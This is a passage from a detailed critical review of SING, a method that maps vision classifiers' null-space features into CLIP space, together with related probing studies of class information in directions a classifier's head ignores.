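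Levi and Gilboa, who also co-wrote SING, describe another effect that makes angles harder to interpret. CLIP's image vectors form a hollow ellipsoid centred well away from the origin, and common subjects lie closer to the mean direction than rare ones. The cosine between an image and the mean has a correlation of 0.9998 with the image's average similarity to all others. If null removal moves a translated feature towards the mean, the feature becomes more generic. Its angle to a distinctive class such as jellyfish may grow for that reason alone, without any sign of another class.

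### How well the translator predicts CLIP vectors

Yadid and colleagues compared their linear translator with three neural networks on 2,000 images from 16 classes, and computed the cosine between each translated feature and the image's actual CLIP vector.

| Translator | Mean cosine | Corresponding angle | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.8946 | 26.5° | 0.0914 |
| Four-layer network | 0.9023 | 25.5° | 0.0843 |
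| Residual network | 0.9045 | 25.2° | 0.0824 |
| Three-layer network | 0.9049 | 25.2° | 0.0822 |

They conclude that the non-linear translators have no significant advantage. The best one lowers the squared error by 10% but improves the angle by little more than a degree, so a linear translator is a reasonable choice. It also makes null-space changes easy to analyse, because a change v always moves the translated feature by Av. However, each classifier needs its own translator, and the supplement gives only one set of figures, without saying which classifier they are for.

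A cosine of 0.8946 is weaker evidence of an accurate translator than it seems, because CLIP's image vectors are already similar to one another. The average cosine between pairs is 0.47, so a translator that ignored its input and always returned the mean direction would have a mean cosine of √0.47, or about 0.69, with the true vectors. Levi and Gilboa's measurements imply nearly the same baseline. On a set with only 16 classes, a translator that recognised the class and returned the class average would score even higher. The test therefore doesn't show how well the translator captures details that vary within a class, such as background and pose, which a high IS is supposed to reflect.

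The typical error of 26.5° is also larger than most of the effects SING measures. Small effects can still be meaningful, because f and f̃ go through the same translator, and the part of the error that affects both in the same way need not hide the difference between them.

The comparison requires the translator to handle the difference between f and f̃ correctly, and that difference lies entirely in the null space. A good average cosine doesn't establish this, because if the row-space part of the features is enough to predict most of the CLIP vector, the weights on the null component could be wrong without lowering the score much. In the original three-feature example, two translators fitted both images perfectly but disagreed about the effect of null removal. It would be useful to fit another translator to Πₚf alone. If it predicted CLIP vectors as well as the full translator, the null component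 would add nothing to a linear prediction of them.

### Three further checks

Yadid and colleagues first checked the logits by adding three kinds of change to the features, all of the same length: one in the null space, one in a random direction, and one along a row-space direction that strongly affects the logits. As the algebra guarantees, only the null-space changes left the logits almost unchanged, so the experiment mainly confirms that the software found the right subspace and doesn't test the translator. The random changes are an imperfect contrast to the null-space ones because a random vector lies partly in the null space.

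In the second check, they removed the null component from 500,000 feature vectors and trained new classifier heads on them, once before and once after translation into CLIP space. Across the networks they studied, the two sets of accuracies had a correlation of 0.972. Translation therefore preserves class information in the row space consistently across networks. But the correlation could be high even if translation lowered every network's accuracy by the same amount. The networks' ImageNet accuracies also range widely, from 71.6% to 89.9%, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain. More importantly, the vectors have no null components, so the result cannot validate the translation of null components, on which IS and AS depend.

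The third check replaced CLIP with EVA02, another vision-language model. The ratio of IS to AS still ranked five classifiers in the same order, so the order is less likely to come from a peculiarity of CLIP. The check does not address the concerns about regression and the shared null component, because the features and the fitting procedure are the same for both target spaces.

### Steering features towards a text prompt

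Null removal examines what an image's null component contains. SING can also add a new null-space vector, chosen to make the translated feature resemble a given prompt. With z = T(f), the method starts from the cosine similarity

s = z·t / (‖z‖‖t‖)

and computes its gradient with respect to the features, which is the direction in feature space that raises the similarity fastest. For a linear translator and a text vector t of length one, this gradient is

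g = Aᵀ(t − sz/‖z‖) / ‖z‖

Moving along g would usually change the logits, so the method projects it onto the null space, scales the result to length one, and takes a step of size ε:

d = Πₙg / ‖Πₙg‖

f̃ = f + εd

In the two-dimensional example, let (0, 1) be the text vector for "an image of B". The class A image translates to (5, 3), which is 59.0° from this prompt. The gradient is (0.05, 0.13, −0.08). Only the third feature is in the null space, so d = (0, 0, −1). A step of size 4 gives the features (2, 1, −1), which translate to (1, 3), 18.4° from the prompt. The AS is +40.6°. The logits are still (2, 1), so the head still assigns the image to A, although the translated feature is now closer to the prompt for B.

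In the example, a step of 5 aligns the translated feature exactly with the prompt, and a longer step overshoots. To compare networks, Yadid and colleagues choose the step for each one so that IS is 40°. The translated features then move equally far in every network, but the steps may differ in length in the original feature spaces. One network may need a far less realistic change there than another.

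Steering provides weaker evidence than null removal about what a network stores. Null removal subtracts something the network computed from an actual image, whereas steering adds a vector that may not resemble the null component of any image. Steering also uses the same translator to choose the direction and to measure the result. As long as Πₙg is not zero, a small enough step must raise the similarity to the prompt. How far the feature can move is more informative, but this depends partly on the number of null dimensions. The null space of the 1,024-feature DinoViT head could have as few as 24 dimensions, in which case steering can move the translated feature in at most 24 independent directions. ResNet-50 has at least 1,048 null dimensions, more than the 512 dimensions of the CLIP version that Levi and Gilboa studied, so steering could in principle move the translated feature in any direction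 in that CLIP space.

### Pictures of the translated features

Yadid and colleagues make the changes visible with UnCLIP, a two-stage image generator. The first stage turns text into a CLIP image vector, and the second, a diffusion decoder, generates an image from that vector by gradually removing noise. SING skips the first stage and gives T(f) and T(f̃) to the decoder of Karlo, an openly available version of UnCLIP.

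To make the pictures comparable, the researchers rescale T(f̃) to the length of T(f) and start both pictures from the same random noise. CLIP compares vectors by angle, so a change in length could distort the picture. With the same noise, the same vector always yields the same picture, so any difference between the two comes from the translated features.

The decoder still has to fill in details that the CLIP vector doesn't specify, and the translator's errors carry over into the picture. In the supplement's example, null-space changes to one feature vector kept the overall class recognisable across four noise samples, while random and row-space changes of equal length altered the content more. Yadid and colleagues use such pictures only as illustrations and base their quantitative claims on logits and CLIP vectors. The picture generated from T(f̃) is also not a member of an equivalent pair,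 because passing it through the original classifier would not necessarily produce the features f̃, or even the same logits.

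## Results of null removal and steering in ImageNet classifiers

Yadid and colleagues used SING to compare five ImageNet classifiers with different designs and training histories:

- ResNet-50, the standard convolutional network from the earlier examples.
- ResNeXt-101, a larger relative of ResNet-50 that first learned from photographs with noisy labels.
- BiT-ResNet (BiT stands for Big Transfer), which first learned from a larger labelled collection.
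- EfficientNet, a convolutional network trained with Noisy Student, a method in which one network learns partly from labels that another network assigned.
- DinoViT, a vision transformer pretrained with DINO, a method that needs no labels.

For each network, they collected 10,000 feature vectors from all 1,000 classes and fitted a separate translator. They then removed the null component from each vector and computed the image score (IS) and the attribute score (AS) for the correct class.

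### The ranking of the five networks

Yadid and colleagues rank the networks by the ratio of IS to AS. A high ratio means null removal changed the translated feature a lot overall but hardly changed how well it fits the name of its class. DinoViT had the highest ratio and ResNeXt-101 the lowest. AS for ResNeXt-101 was high and varied widely between images. The ranking was the same when they used EVA02 instead of CLIP.

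They interpret a high AS as leakage, meaning that directions that don't affect the head's output contain class information. They say that ResNeXt-101 and ResNet-50 have this leakage, and that DinoViT keeps the meaning of a class more stable when the null component changes. They consider leakage a weakness that may make a network easier to attack.

Their description of leakage includes cases where a change along ignored directions alters the classifier's confidence or predicted class. A change in the exact null space cannot alter either one, so a high AS is not evidence of such effects.

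The ranking also doesn't follow accuracy, so the accuracy figures don't show that leakage harms a classifier. ResNeXt-101 has the worst ratio but correctly classifies 82.6% of ImageNet test images, close to DinoViT's 84.0% and well above ResNet-50's 76.1%.

Yadid and colleagues suggest that DinoViT did well because it was pretrained on a large and diverse set of images beyond ImageNet. This explanation is weak, because ResNeXt-101 was also trained on a very large outside collection and came last. Also, Caron and colleagues, whose 2021 paper introduced DINO and is the cited source for DinoViT, pretrained their networks on ImageNet itself, without the labels.

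The supplement extends the comparison to more networks, including two older convolutional networks (VGG-16 and VGG-19) and several large transformers. Yadid and colleagues draw no further conclusions from these additional results in the text.

The EfficientNet is version B4 in the paper but the much smaller B0 in the supplement's list. The wider comparison has 12 networks according to the paper and the supplement's figure caption, but 13 according to the supplement's list. The method section describes the model comparison as a proof of concept on 16 classes, while the results cover all 1,000. These discrepancies don't overturn the ranking, but the EfficientNet version matters below because B4 and B0 have null spaces of different sizes.

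### Why small movements get a high ratio

The ratio is meant to be high for networks whose null space holds a lot of content unrelated to the class, but it can also be high simply because null removal barely moves a network's features.

Suppose null removal moves a translated feature sideways, in a direction perpendicular to both the feature and the class prompt. Such a movement has no particular connection to the class. If the feature starts at an angle θ from the prompt, the new angle θ′ satisfies

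cos θ′ = cos θ · cos IS

For θ = 81°, the average angle between images and captions derived earlier, this gives:

| IS | Size of AS | IS/AS |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.14° | 72 |
| 20° | 0.55° | 37 |
| 40° | 2.12° | 19 |

Doubling the movement halves the ratio, even though its direction is equally unrelated to the class in every row. Real movements also have a component towards or away from the prompt. For small angles, this component adds to IS and AS in proportion, so it weakens the effect but does not remove it.

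A network with a small null component thus has an advantage in the ranking. It would be fairer to compare AS among images with similar IS, or to report how much AS exceeds the value that a sideways movement of the same size would produce.

### Differences between classes

Yadid and colleagues also examined AS for each class. For DinoViT, its absolute value was typically below 1°, well under the 4° threshold in *SING*. For ResNet-50, it was larger and varied more between classes, with porcupine and sports car among the classes that changed most.

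They suggest that ResNet-50 may rely on misleading cues and leave some class information in the null space. The AS results support only the second claim, and only to the extent that the translator is reliable. The head cannot use anything in its null space, so a large AS doesn't show which cues the head uses.

They found no significant correlation between the two networks' rankings of the classes, and concluded that leakage depends more on the network than on the classes. They may be right, but this comparison could easily miss a shared pattern. Nearly all of DinoViT's values lie within 1° of zero, so small errors can reorder the classes. The ranking would be especially noisy if it used only the same 10,000 vectors, about ten images per class. Comparing ResNet-50 with ResNeXt-101 would be more informative because both have larger values.

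### The camel and the jellyfish

AS works with any text prompt, so it can also measure whether null removal changes how well the features match a concept other than the class. For DinoViT, Yadid and colleagues used about 1,300 images each of Arabian camels and jellyfish, and compared the translated features with 30 concepts before and after null removal.

For camels, null removal hardly changed the angle to any concept. Of the concepts tested, "desert" was closest to the camel features. Yadid and colleagues propose that a small AS for a loosely related concept can indicate a spurious correlation, in this case that the classifier uses the desert background to recognise camels.

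The result is compatible with that idea but doesn't establish it. Camel photographs often show deserts, so an accurate translator should place them near "desert" whatever the classifier does. The small AS suggests that the desert content comes from the row-space part of the features. But the row space contains everything that affects any of the 1,000 logits, so the desert content may affect the logits for other classes without changing the camel logit. To test for a spurious correlation, one could move features along the desert direction within the row space and measure the change in the camel logit, or test the network on photographs of camels in snow.

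Jellyfish features had substantially larger AS values. Yadid and colleagues conclude that these concepts are closely tied to directions the head ignores for this class. This result is an exception because DinoViT has few ignored directions, and it shows that even a small null space can noticeably affect the translated features.

The interpretation depends on the signs of the changes. If null removal moved jellyfish features away from "jellyfish" and "ocean" but not from unrelated concepts, the null component probably contained information specific to jellyfish. If it moved them away from all 30 concepts by similar amounts, the simpler explanation would be a general shift relative to CLIP's text region.

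### Steering a sports car towards a jellyfish

In the steering experiment, Yadid and colleagues moved sports car features towards the prompt "an image of a jellyfish", with an IS of 40° for every network. The table shows the resulting |AS| towards that prompt, with its standard deviation, and the size of each null space. The sizes are calculated from each architecture's standard width, or from the code in the supplement for DinoViT.

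| Network | Features | Least null dimensions | Share of feature space | \|AS\| towards jellyfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4 | 1,792 | 792 | 44% | 12.38° ± 0.52° |
| (if B0 instead) | 1,280 | 280 | 22% | |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 1,048 | 51% | 12.04° ± 0.25° |
| ResNeXt-101 | 2,048 | 1,048 | 51% | 11.15° ± 0.53° |
| BiT-ResNet | 2,048 | 1,048 | 51% | 9.19° ± 0.31° |
| DinoViT | 1,024 | 24 | 2.3% | 5.0° ± 0.59° |

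Yadid and colleagues conclude that DinoViT is the hardest to steer in this way and that EfficientNet and ResNet-50 are easier. They also generated pictures from steered ResNet-50 features. The pictures shifted visibly towards an Arabian camel, a starfish, a pirate, a jellyfish or a jeep, while the logits stayed the same. They see a security risk, since someone could change what the features mean without changing the classifier's decision. However, an attacker would need either access to the features inside the network or an input image that produces the altered features.

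The networks rank differently for steering than for null removal. ResNeXt-101 had the lowest IS/AS ratio under null removal but ranks third in how far it can be steered. The rankings can differ because steering depends less on what the network computed for an image than on which directions are available and how the translator treats them.

Steering succeeds partly by construction, because the same translator chooses the direction and measures the result. An IS of 40° is also a large movement. It exceeds the 36.2° of the most altered picture in the supplement's visual guide and is about two-thirds of the typical 62° between unrelated photographs in CLIP.

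### How much the number of null dimensions explains

DinoViT's small null space could account for much of its apparent resistance to steering. With only 24 directions available, the steering method usually cannot aim very accurately at the prompt.

Let φ be the angle between the direction in which the translated feature moves and the direction that leads straight to the prompt. Then the new angle to the prompt satisfies

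cos θ′ = cos θ · cos IS + sin θ · sin IS · cos φ

If the translator maps d null directions to random perpendicular directions of equal length in an n-dimensional CLIP space, the best available direction has cos φ ≈ √(d/n). With d = 24, θ = 81° and IS = 40°, the expected AS is about 5.9° for a 512-dimensional version of CLIP and 4.4° for a 768-dimensional one. The measured value for DinoViT was 5.0°, which is about what 24 directions with no special relationship to jellyfish would produce.

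The same calculation fails for ResNet-50. With 1,048 null dimensions, the translated feature could move straight towards the prompt, which would give an AS of 40°, but the measured AS is 12°. Real translators give some CLIP directions much more weight than others. Moving towards a text prompt also partly means leaving the region that contains image vectors, and a translator fitted to image vectors is unlikely to reach outside it. The calculation therefore shows that 24 dimensions are enough to explain a low AS, but not that they actually cause it.

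The number of dimensions cannot explain some of the differences in the table. ResNet-50, ResNeXt-101 and BiT-ResNet have the same minimum number of null dimensions, yet their steering results range from 9.19° to 12.04°. EfficientNet has fewer but got the highest value, though its lead over ResNet-50 is smaller than its standard deviation. In the null-removal comparison, ResNeXt-101 had a lower ratio than the other two networks with 2,048 features. These differences are better evidence than the gap between DinoViT and the rest that training or architecture affects the null space.

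The number of dimensions also affects null removal. A vector in a random direction would have 15% of its length in the null space of the DinoViT head and 72% in that of the ResNet-50 head (the square roots of the shares in the table). Null removal would then move DinoViT's features about a fifth as far as ResNet-50's. If the translators reacted similarly to movements of equal length, this would lower both IS and AS, and raise their ratio for the reason given above.

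All of this assumes that DinoViT has 1,024 features, which is a default setting in the supplement's code. Neither the paper nor the supplement identifies the exact trained network. The vision transformers that Caron and colleagues released with the original DINO paper have 384 or 768 features, so DinoViT seems to be a different model.

At either of those widths, the head would normally have no null space. Null removal would then do nothing, so DinoViT would trivially get a perfect AS of zero. The steering result makes this unlikely, because a movement of 40° would be impossible without a null space. The 1,024-feature version is therefore more plausible, but the number of null dimensions should be computed from the weights, because singular values below the software's cut-off could raise it above the minimum of 24.

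### A large AS can come from a redundant copy

Even a large AS in a network with a large null space doesn't show that the head is missing useful class information. In the three-feature example, null removal lowered the class A score from 1 to 0.05 under the smallest translator that fits both images, although the two remaining features still identify the class perfectly. Half the difference between the two images is (0.5, −0.5, 3), whose squared length is 9.5. The third feature, which the head ignores, contributes 9 of this, so it gets about 95% of the translator's squared weight, which is why the score falls so far.

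The size of this effect depends on the scale of the copy. Let the third feature be +k for class A and −k for class B, so that the images have features (2, 1, k) and (1, 2, −k). The smallest translator that fits has weights

(0.5, −0.5, k) / (k² + 0.5)

and after null removal the class A score is 0.5/(k² + 0.5).

| k | Share of squared weight on the ignored feature | Class A score after null removal |
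|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.67 |
| 1 | 67% | 0.33 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |

In every row, the ignored feature identifies the class perfectly but adds nothing to the information the head already uses. Only the feature's scale changes between rows, yet the effect of null removal goes from negligible to almost total. A ridge penalty would not change this, because in this example it shrinks all three weights by the same factor.

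A small AS therefore doesn't prove that the null component lacks class information. In the first row, null removal lowers the score by only 2%, but the sign of the ignored feature still identifies the class every time. DinoViT's null component might likewise identify many classes but be too small to have much influence through the translator.

With thousands of real images, the translator also accounts for variation within classes and gives less weight to features that are noisy predictors of the CLIP vector. This limits the weight on a poor copy, but the translator can still divide its weight between good copies according to their scale.

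For future work, Yadid and colleagues suggest two remedies for leakage: fine-tuning a network with augmented images so that AS becomes small for essential concepts, and changing the head's weights so that useful information moves from the null space into the row space. If the null component only repeats what the logits contain, neither remedy gives the head new information about the class. A network could also reduce its AS just by shrinking its null component, as the first row of the table illustrates.

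### Null removal also deletes the average

A large AS can also come from the part of the null component that all images share. A variant of the example shows how large this effect can be.

If we change the class B image so that the third feature is 3 for both classes, class A has features (2, 1, 3) and class B has (1, 2, 3). In this example, the CLIP vectors have two dimensions, with (1, 1) for the class A image and (−1, 1) for the class B image. The second number is the same for both, much as real CLIP vectors share a large common part.

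If the translator has no constant term, the smallest one that fits is

T(f) = (f₁ − f₂, (f₁ + f₂ + 2f₃)/9)

It uses the third feature to help produce the constant second number. Null removal moves the class A image from (1, 1) to (1, 1/3). If the text vector for class A is (1, 0), the angle to the correct prompt falls from 45° to 18.4°, which gives an AS of +26.6° and an IS of 26.6°. By symmetry, the class B image gets the same scores with its own prompt, (−1, 0).

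*SING* takes a positive AS to mean that the null component had been suppressing the concept. By that rule, the same null component, 3, would suppress class A in one image and class B in the other. Replacing each null component with the average one leaves both images unchanged, so AS and IS are zero. Adding a constant term to the translator also avoids the problem here.

The average could affect networks differently because their null components can differ in average length and their translators can depend on those components to different degrees. This could also explain differences among networks with equally large null spaces.

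### Controls that could settle the question

As of October 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication of these results or a reply to them. Several controls that are fairly easy to run would help separate class information from the effects of dimension, scale and the shared average.

To compare subspaces of equal dimension, one could remove random 24-dimensional parts of ResNet-50's null space and check the results against DinoViT's. On average, each part would contain 24/1,048 of the null component's squared length, or about 15% of its length. If ResNet-50's AS dropped to DinoViT's level, the original gap would be weak evidence about how the two networks encode classes. Random parts may miss the most important directions, so it would be worth repeating the test with the 24 null directions along which the features vary most.

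The wider comparison already includes DenseNet-121, ConvNeXt-Base, DeiT-3-L and EVA-02-L, which all have 1,024 features in their standard versions. With 1,000 classes, their heads also have at least 24 null dimensions. If DinoViT still had a clearly higher ratio than these four, its training would be a more convincing explanation.

Training new heads on 100 of the classes, with the backbones frozen, would also reduce the difference. The null space would then take up at least 95% of the feature space for ResNet-50 and 90% for DinoViT. The new heads would have different null spaces from the original ones, so this would be more a test of the backbones than of the published classifiers.

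Removing a random subspace of the feature space, equal in size to the null space, would provide a baseline within a single network. For ResNet-50, this would mean removing 1,048 random dimensions and comparing the effect with that of null removal. Training theory predicts that the null space contains less class information than a random subspace of the same size. If both removals had the same effect on AS, the comparison would give no evidence that training had moved class information out of the null space.

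If replacing null components with their average instead of with zero removes most of a network's AS, the original effect came largely from the average. Any remaining AS could still come from background differences that happen to affect the fit with the class prompt.

**Swapping null components.** To isolate the class, one could give image i the null component of another image j:

f̃ = Πₚfᵢ + Πₙfⱼ

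Replacing image i's null component with image j's leaves the logits of i unchanged. Image j would come from the same class as i in half of the trials and from a different class in the rest. Both kinds of swap change things like background and lighting, but only a swap between classes also changes any class information in the null component.

The translator in the example is (1, −1, 6)/19. Replacing the class A image's null component with that of the class B image changes its features from (2, 1, 3) to (2, 1, −3) and lowers its score from 1 to −0.89. If the null component came from another class A image, whose third feature was 2, the score would fall only to 0.68.

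With a linear translator, the average outcome has a simple form. If image i belongs to class k, the average translated feature after swaps with class l differs from the average after swaps within class k by

AΠₙ(μₗ − μₖ)

Here μₖ and μₗ are the class means and A is the translator's matrix. The shared average cancels. In a fully collapsed network, the difference would be zero on the training images because all classes would have the same null component.

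Measuring the angle to both class names for each swap would help rule out a general shift relative to CLIP's text region. If the null component carries class information, the swap should bring the translated feature closer to the name of class l relative to the name of class k. The test also avoids the unusual zero vectors that null removal creates, because every null component in a swap comes from a real image. It can still produce unlikely combinations, such as the row-space component of a sports car with the null component of a jellyfish.

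One could choose the steering direction with one translator and measure the result with another, fitted on different images. A sharp fall in the AS would mean that the first measurement mostly reflected errors specific to one translator. Steering within random subspaces of the same dimension would show how much success to expect from the number of directions alone. Reporting the length of each step relative to that of the null components of real images would also help.

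None of these controls can distinguish redundant class information from new information. In the swap test, for instance, a null component that only repeats class information the head already has would do as well as one that could correct the head's mistakes.

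## Reading the class from the null component with probes

Probes can separate redundant class information from new information without CLIP. To test the null component, one projects the features of labelled images onto the null space of the linear head and trains a linear probe on the projected vectors. The probe's accuracy on new images measures how much class information a linear rule can recover from directions that don't affect the head's output.

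### The comparisons a probe needs

The accuracy of a null-component probe means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of the same kind of probe trained on several other inputs. These inputs are shown here for a ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes.

| Probe input | Dimensions | What the comparison is for |
|---|---|---|
| Null component | 1,048 | The quantity of interest |
| Full features | 2,048 | The best a linear probe can do |
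| Row-space part | 1,000 | Whether the null component adds anything |
| Random subspace | 1,048 | What any part of the features of this size contains |
| Nothing (guessing) | 0 | Chance, 0.1% if all classes are equally common |

The comparison between the full features and the row-space part tests for redundancy. If the full features give better predictions on new images, the null component contains class information that a linear rule cannot get from the logits.

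The logits and the row-space part can be computed from each other, since Πₚf = W†(ℓ − b), so a probe on the logits can replace a probe on the row-space part. In practice, the two probes may differ slightly because of directions with small singular values.

Beating chance is a weak test for a probe on the null component. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* found that classes become easier to separate linearly with each layer, so at the penultimate layer even a random half of the feature space may be enough for an accurate probe. As with null removal, a random subspace of the same size is a stricter baseline than chance.

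The random subspace also helps control for the probe's capacity. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a probe's accuracy reflects its own capacity as well as the information in its input. A linear probe from 1,048 dimensions to 1,000 classes has more than a million weights, enough to fit many accidental patterns in its training images. A probe on a random subspace of equal size has the same number of weights.

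A successful probe shows that information is present, not that the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses. The network may not use the information that most probes find, but the final layer certainly does not use information in the exact null component.

### Projection heads in self-supervised learning

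The closest published test uses networks that learn without labels, through contrastive learning. The network receives two altered copies of each image, for instance cropped or recoloured, and training makes its outputs similar for the two copies and dissimilar for different images. These outputs come from a small extra module, the projection head. Researchers discard it after training and use its input features, which work better for other tasks.

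To find out why, Gupta, Ajanthan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving the Role of Projection Head in Self-Supervised Learning*, used a linear projection head to split the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50 into a row-space part and a null component. They then trained linear probes to predict image labels from the full features, each of the two parts, and the head's output. They used the contrastive method SimCLR on three smaller datasets. On ImageNet they used SimSiam, which makes the two copies of an image similar without comparing them to other images.

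| Dataset | Method | Head outputs | Least null dimensions | Null component compared with head output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SimCLR | 128 | 1,920 | Better |
| STL-10 | SimCLR | 128 | 1,920 | Better |
| TinyImageNet | SimCLR | 128 | 1,920 | Better |
| ImageNet | SimSiam | 2,048 | 0 | Worse, but well above guessing |

Probes on the full features did best throughout, and probes on the null component were competitive with them. For a linear probe, the head's output is equivalent to the row-space part of the features, so the null component must have added class information.

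However, a head with 128 outputs removes only 6% of the dimensions. A random subspace of 1,920 dimensions would probably lose very little accuracy too. In a separate analysis, Gupta and colleagues found that the features spanned 1,173 more dimensions than the outputs of a linear head, so the null component had far more room for class information than the 128 outputs did. They compared the null component's accuracy with random guessing, not with a random subspace, so their result doesn't show whether training put more or less class information there than elsewhere.

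The ImageNet result is harder to interpret. A square 2,048 × 2,048 head has a null space only if its rows are linearly dependent. The paper computes the row-space projector with the same formula as Cook and colleagues, but that formula requires independent rows, and if a square head has independent rows, every null component is zero. The probe beat guessing, so the head presumably had a rank below 2,048 and the software used a more general pseudoinverse. The paper doesn't give the rank. The probe on the null component may have been less accurate on ImageNet because the component was smaller, because the head had 16 times as many outputs, or because SimSiam works differently.

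A projection head also differs from a supervised classifier's head in ways that make class information in its null space less surprising. In a settled supervised head, errors about the class cannot covary with null components on the training images. A contrastive head is trained without labels, and its errors are about telling images apart, so they put no such limit on class information. The loss also trains the head to remove from its output whatever the alterations change. If training recolours the images, the output should contain less information about colour, even though colour may help to identify a class. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the head helps by confining this removal of information to a subspace.

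Another of their experiments supports part of this explanation. On TinyImageNet, a linear probe on the features reached 35.0% when the network was trained without a projection head, 46.4% with a fixed random linear head, and 50.6% with a trained non-linear head. Nearly three quarters of the gain therefore came with a head that hadn't learned which directions to ignore, so just having many directions that the loss doesn't reach directly seems to help.

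No one appears to have published the full set of comparisons for a supervised image classifier. Yadid and colleagues covered one row of the first table when they trained new heads on row-space parts to check their translator.

More recently, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, compared the internal features and outputs of three models that answer questions about images. They asked each model whether a certain object was in a picture and requested a one-word reply. Linear probes on the internal features recovered almost everything about the scene, including the colours of objects that the question didn't mention. Probes on the logits for "yes" and "no" mainly recovered things that affect the answer, such as how noisy the image was. With more logits, probes could also recover details like the size and material of the object in question.

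Keeping two logits amounts to using a head with two rows, and each extra logit can shrink the head's null space. The results are consistent with this, but Fedzechkina and colleagues did not project features onto a null space. They also took the best result from any layer, so some of the information may have been lost before the final layer.

### Learning new classes in an old head's null space

Continual learning trains one network on several tasks in turn. The tasks often share a backbone but have separate heads. If the first head stays fixed, later training can harm performance on the first task only by changing the part of the features that lies in that head's row space. In *Keep Moving*, Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2023) used this fact to study why networks forget.

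A network with 128 features was trained first on CIFAR-10 and then on ten further tasks with ten CIFAR-100 classes each. The null space of the first head had at least 118 dimensions. Methods that penalise changes to important weights kept features from moving in either the null space or its orthogonal complement, and the network learned the last task less well. When the network also trained on stored images from earlier tasks, it kept its accuracy on the first task even though features moved in both subspaces.

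To control the movement directly, they trained a small linear network with 11 hidden units on the digits 0–4 and then on 5–9. During the second task, they multiplied each update to the hidden layer by

αΠₚ + βΠₙ

where the projectors belong to the first head, α controls learning in its row space and β learning in its null space.

| Learning allowed in | α | β | Accuracy on first task | Accuracy on second task |
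|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both subspaces | 1 | 1 | Reduced | High |
| Null space only | 0 | 1 | About as high as with a frozen hidden layer | As high as with unrestricted learning |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | Preserved | Reduced |

Learning only in the row space (α = 1, β = 0) was one corner of a 33 × 33 grid of settings, and the paper draws no separate conclusion from it. With this setting, the algebra does not guarantee that the first head's outputs stay the same.

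When α is zero, training leaves the row-space part of every image's features unchanged, so any improvement over the frozen network must come from information that training added to the first head's null space. This is direct evidence that directions that don't affect a head's output can acquire class information, although only for classes that the head was never trained to recognise.

Non-linear networks need an approximation, because an update to an early layer can affect both subspaces. Anthes and colleagues trained a deep convolutional network on two sets of five CIFAR-10 classes. They used gradients to estimate which weight changes affected the first task, and blocked those changes. The network kept almost all of its accuracy on the first task and learned the second slightly less well than it did without restrictions.

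They measured how far features moved and how accurate each task's head was, but did not try to decode the old classes from the null space. In their earlier *Diagnosing Catastrophe* (2023), they trained new heads for old classes, but on the whole feature vector. After the network had learned further tasks, these heads were much more accurate than the original ones. Their accuracy had jumped when the network first learned those classes and then stayed above its level before the jump, so general-purpose features could not explain all of it.

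*Lost or Hidden?* (2026) reports a similar result for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet in two stages. Realigning the features with a linear map restored most of the probes' accuracy on the first set of classes. Accuracy recovered fully for only one of the training methods, so with the others some information had either disappeared or become harder to read.

Much of the class information thus survives after the old head can no longer use it. Some of it may have moved into that head's null space, or to parts of the row space where the head assigns the wrong class. Probing the old head's null component before and after later training would distinguish these two possibilities.

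### Removing the class round by round

A class may be readable from several directions at once. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, developed iterative null-space projection to remove a property, such as gender, from word vectors, and the same procedure can serve as a test of redundancy:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property.
2. Project all vectors onto that classifier's null space, which makes the classifier useless.
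3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors.
4. Repeat until no new classifier does better than always guessing the most common label.

Each of these null spaces belongs to a probe. If the network's own head replaces the first classifier, step 3 becomes the null-component probe described above, and further rounds test how much class information is left.

Ravfogel and colleagues applied the method to vectors for words with a male or female association. At first, a linear classifier could tell the two groups apart perfectly. Its accuracy fell to 54.4% after 10 rounds and to 49.3%, about chance, after 35. Removing 10 hand-chosen directions instead, such as the difference between "he" and "she", left accuracy at 80.7%. They concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions.

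The number of rounds is a poor measure of redundancy, though. In the three-feature example, the difference between the first two features gives the class, and so does the third feature alone. If the first classifier is the head, the third feature remains, and removing it takes a second round. But a max-margin probe on all three features has weights proportional to (1, −1, 6), like the settled head described earlier, and projecting onto its null space makes the two images identical, so one round removes both copies.

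The same thing seems to happen with real word vectors. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that removing only the direction between the two groups' averages hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds did. Many rounds may therefore be needed partly because each classifier misses the best direction.

Every round also shortens the vectors, as *Shielded Representations* (2023) points out, and enough rounds would reduce them to zero. A probe that fails in a late round may therefore fail because little information of any kind is left. For a ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes, this would happen almost at once. The original head leaves 1,048 dimensions, a second 1,000-class probe could remove up to 1,000 of them, and a third could remove the remaining 48. Testing pairs of classes would make more sense, because each round would then remove only one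 direction.

The test also detects only linear information. After the 35 rounds, a small non-linear network still identified the gender association with 85.0% accuracy. Non-linear class information could survive in an image classifier's null component in the same way.

Researchers also use removal to test whether a model relies on a property. In amnesic probing, described in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022), they remove the property from the features and check whether the model's predictions change. Removing class information that lies in the exact null space never changes the predictions.

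### Finer classes inside nearly collapsed features

Neural collapse predicts that training images with the same label end up with the same features. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, tested how much information the small remaining differences contain. They merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five new labels until its features showed the usual signs of collapse.

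Within each merged class, the features still formed two groups, which matched the original classes. To measure how well they matched, Yang and colleagues reduced the features to two dimensions, divided each merged class into two clusters, and trained a linear probe on the original features with the clusters as labels. The probe recognised the ten original classes in test images with 93% accuracy, about as well as a network trained on all ten labels. The groups were still visible after 1,000 epochs.

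This is possible because a probe can use large weights to amplify a small difference. A probe might therefore find a class in a null component too small to affect SING's scores.

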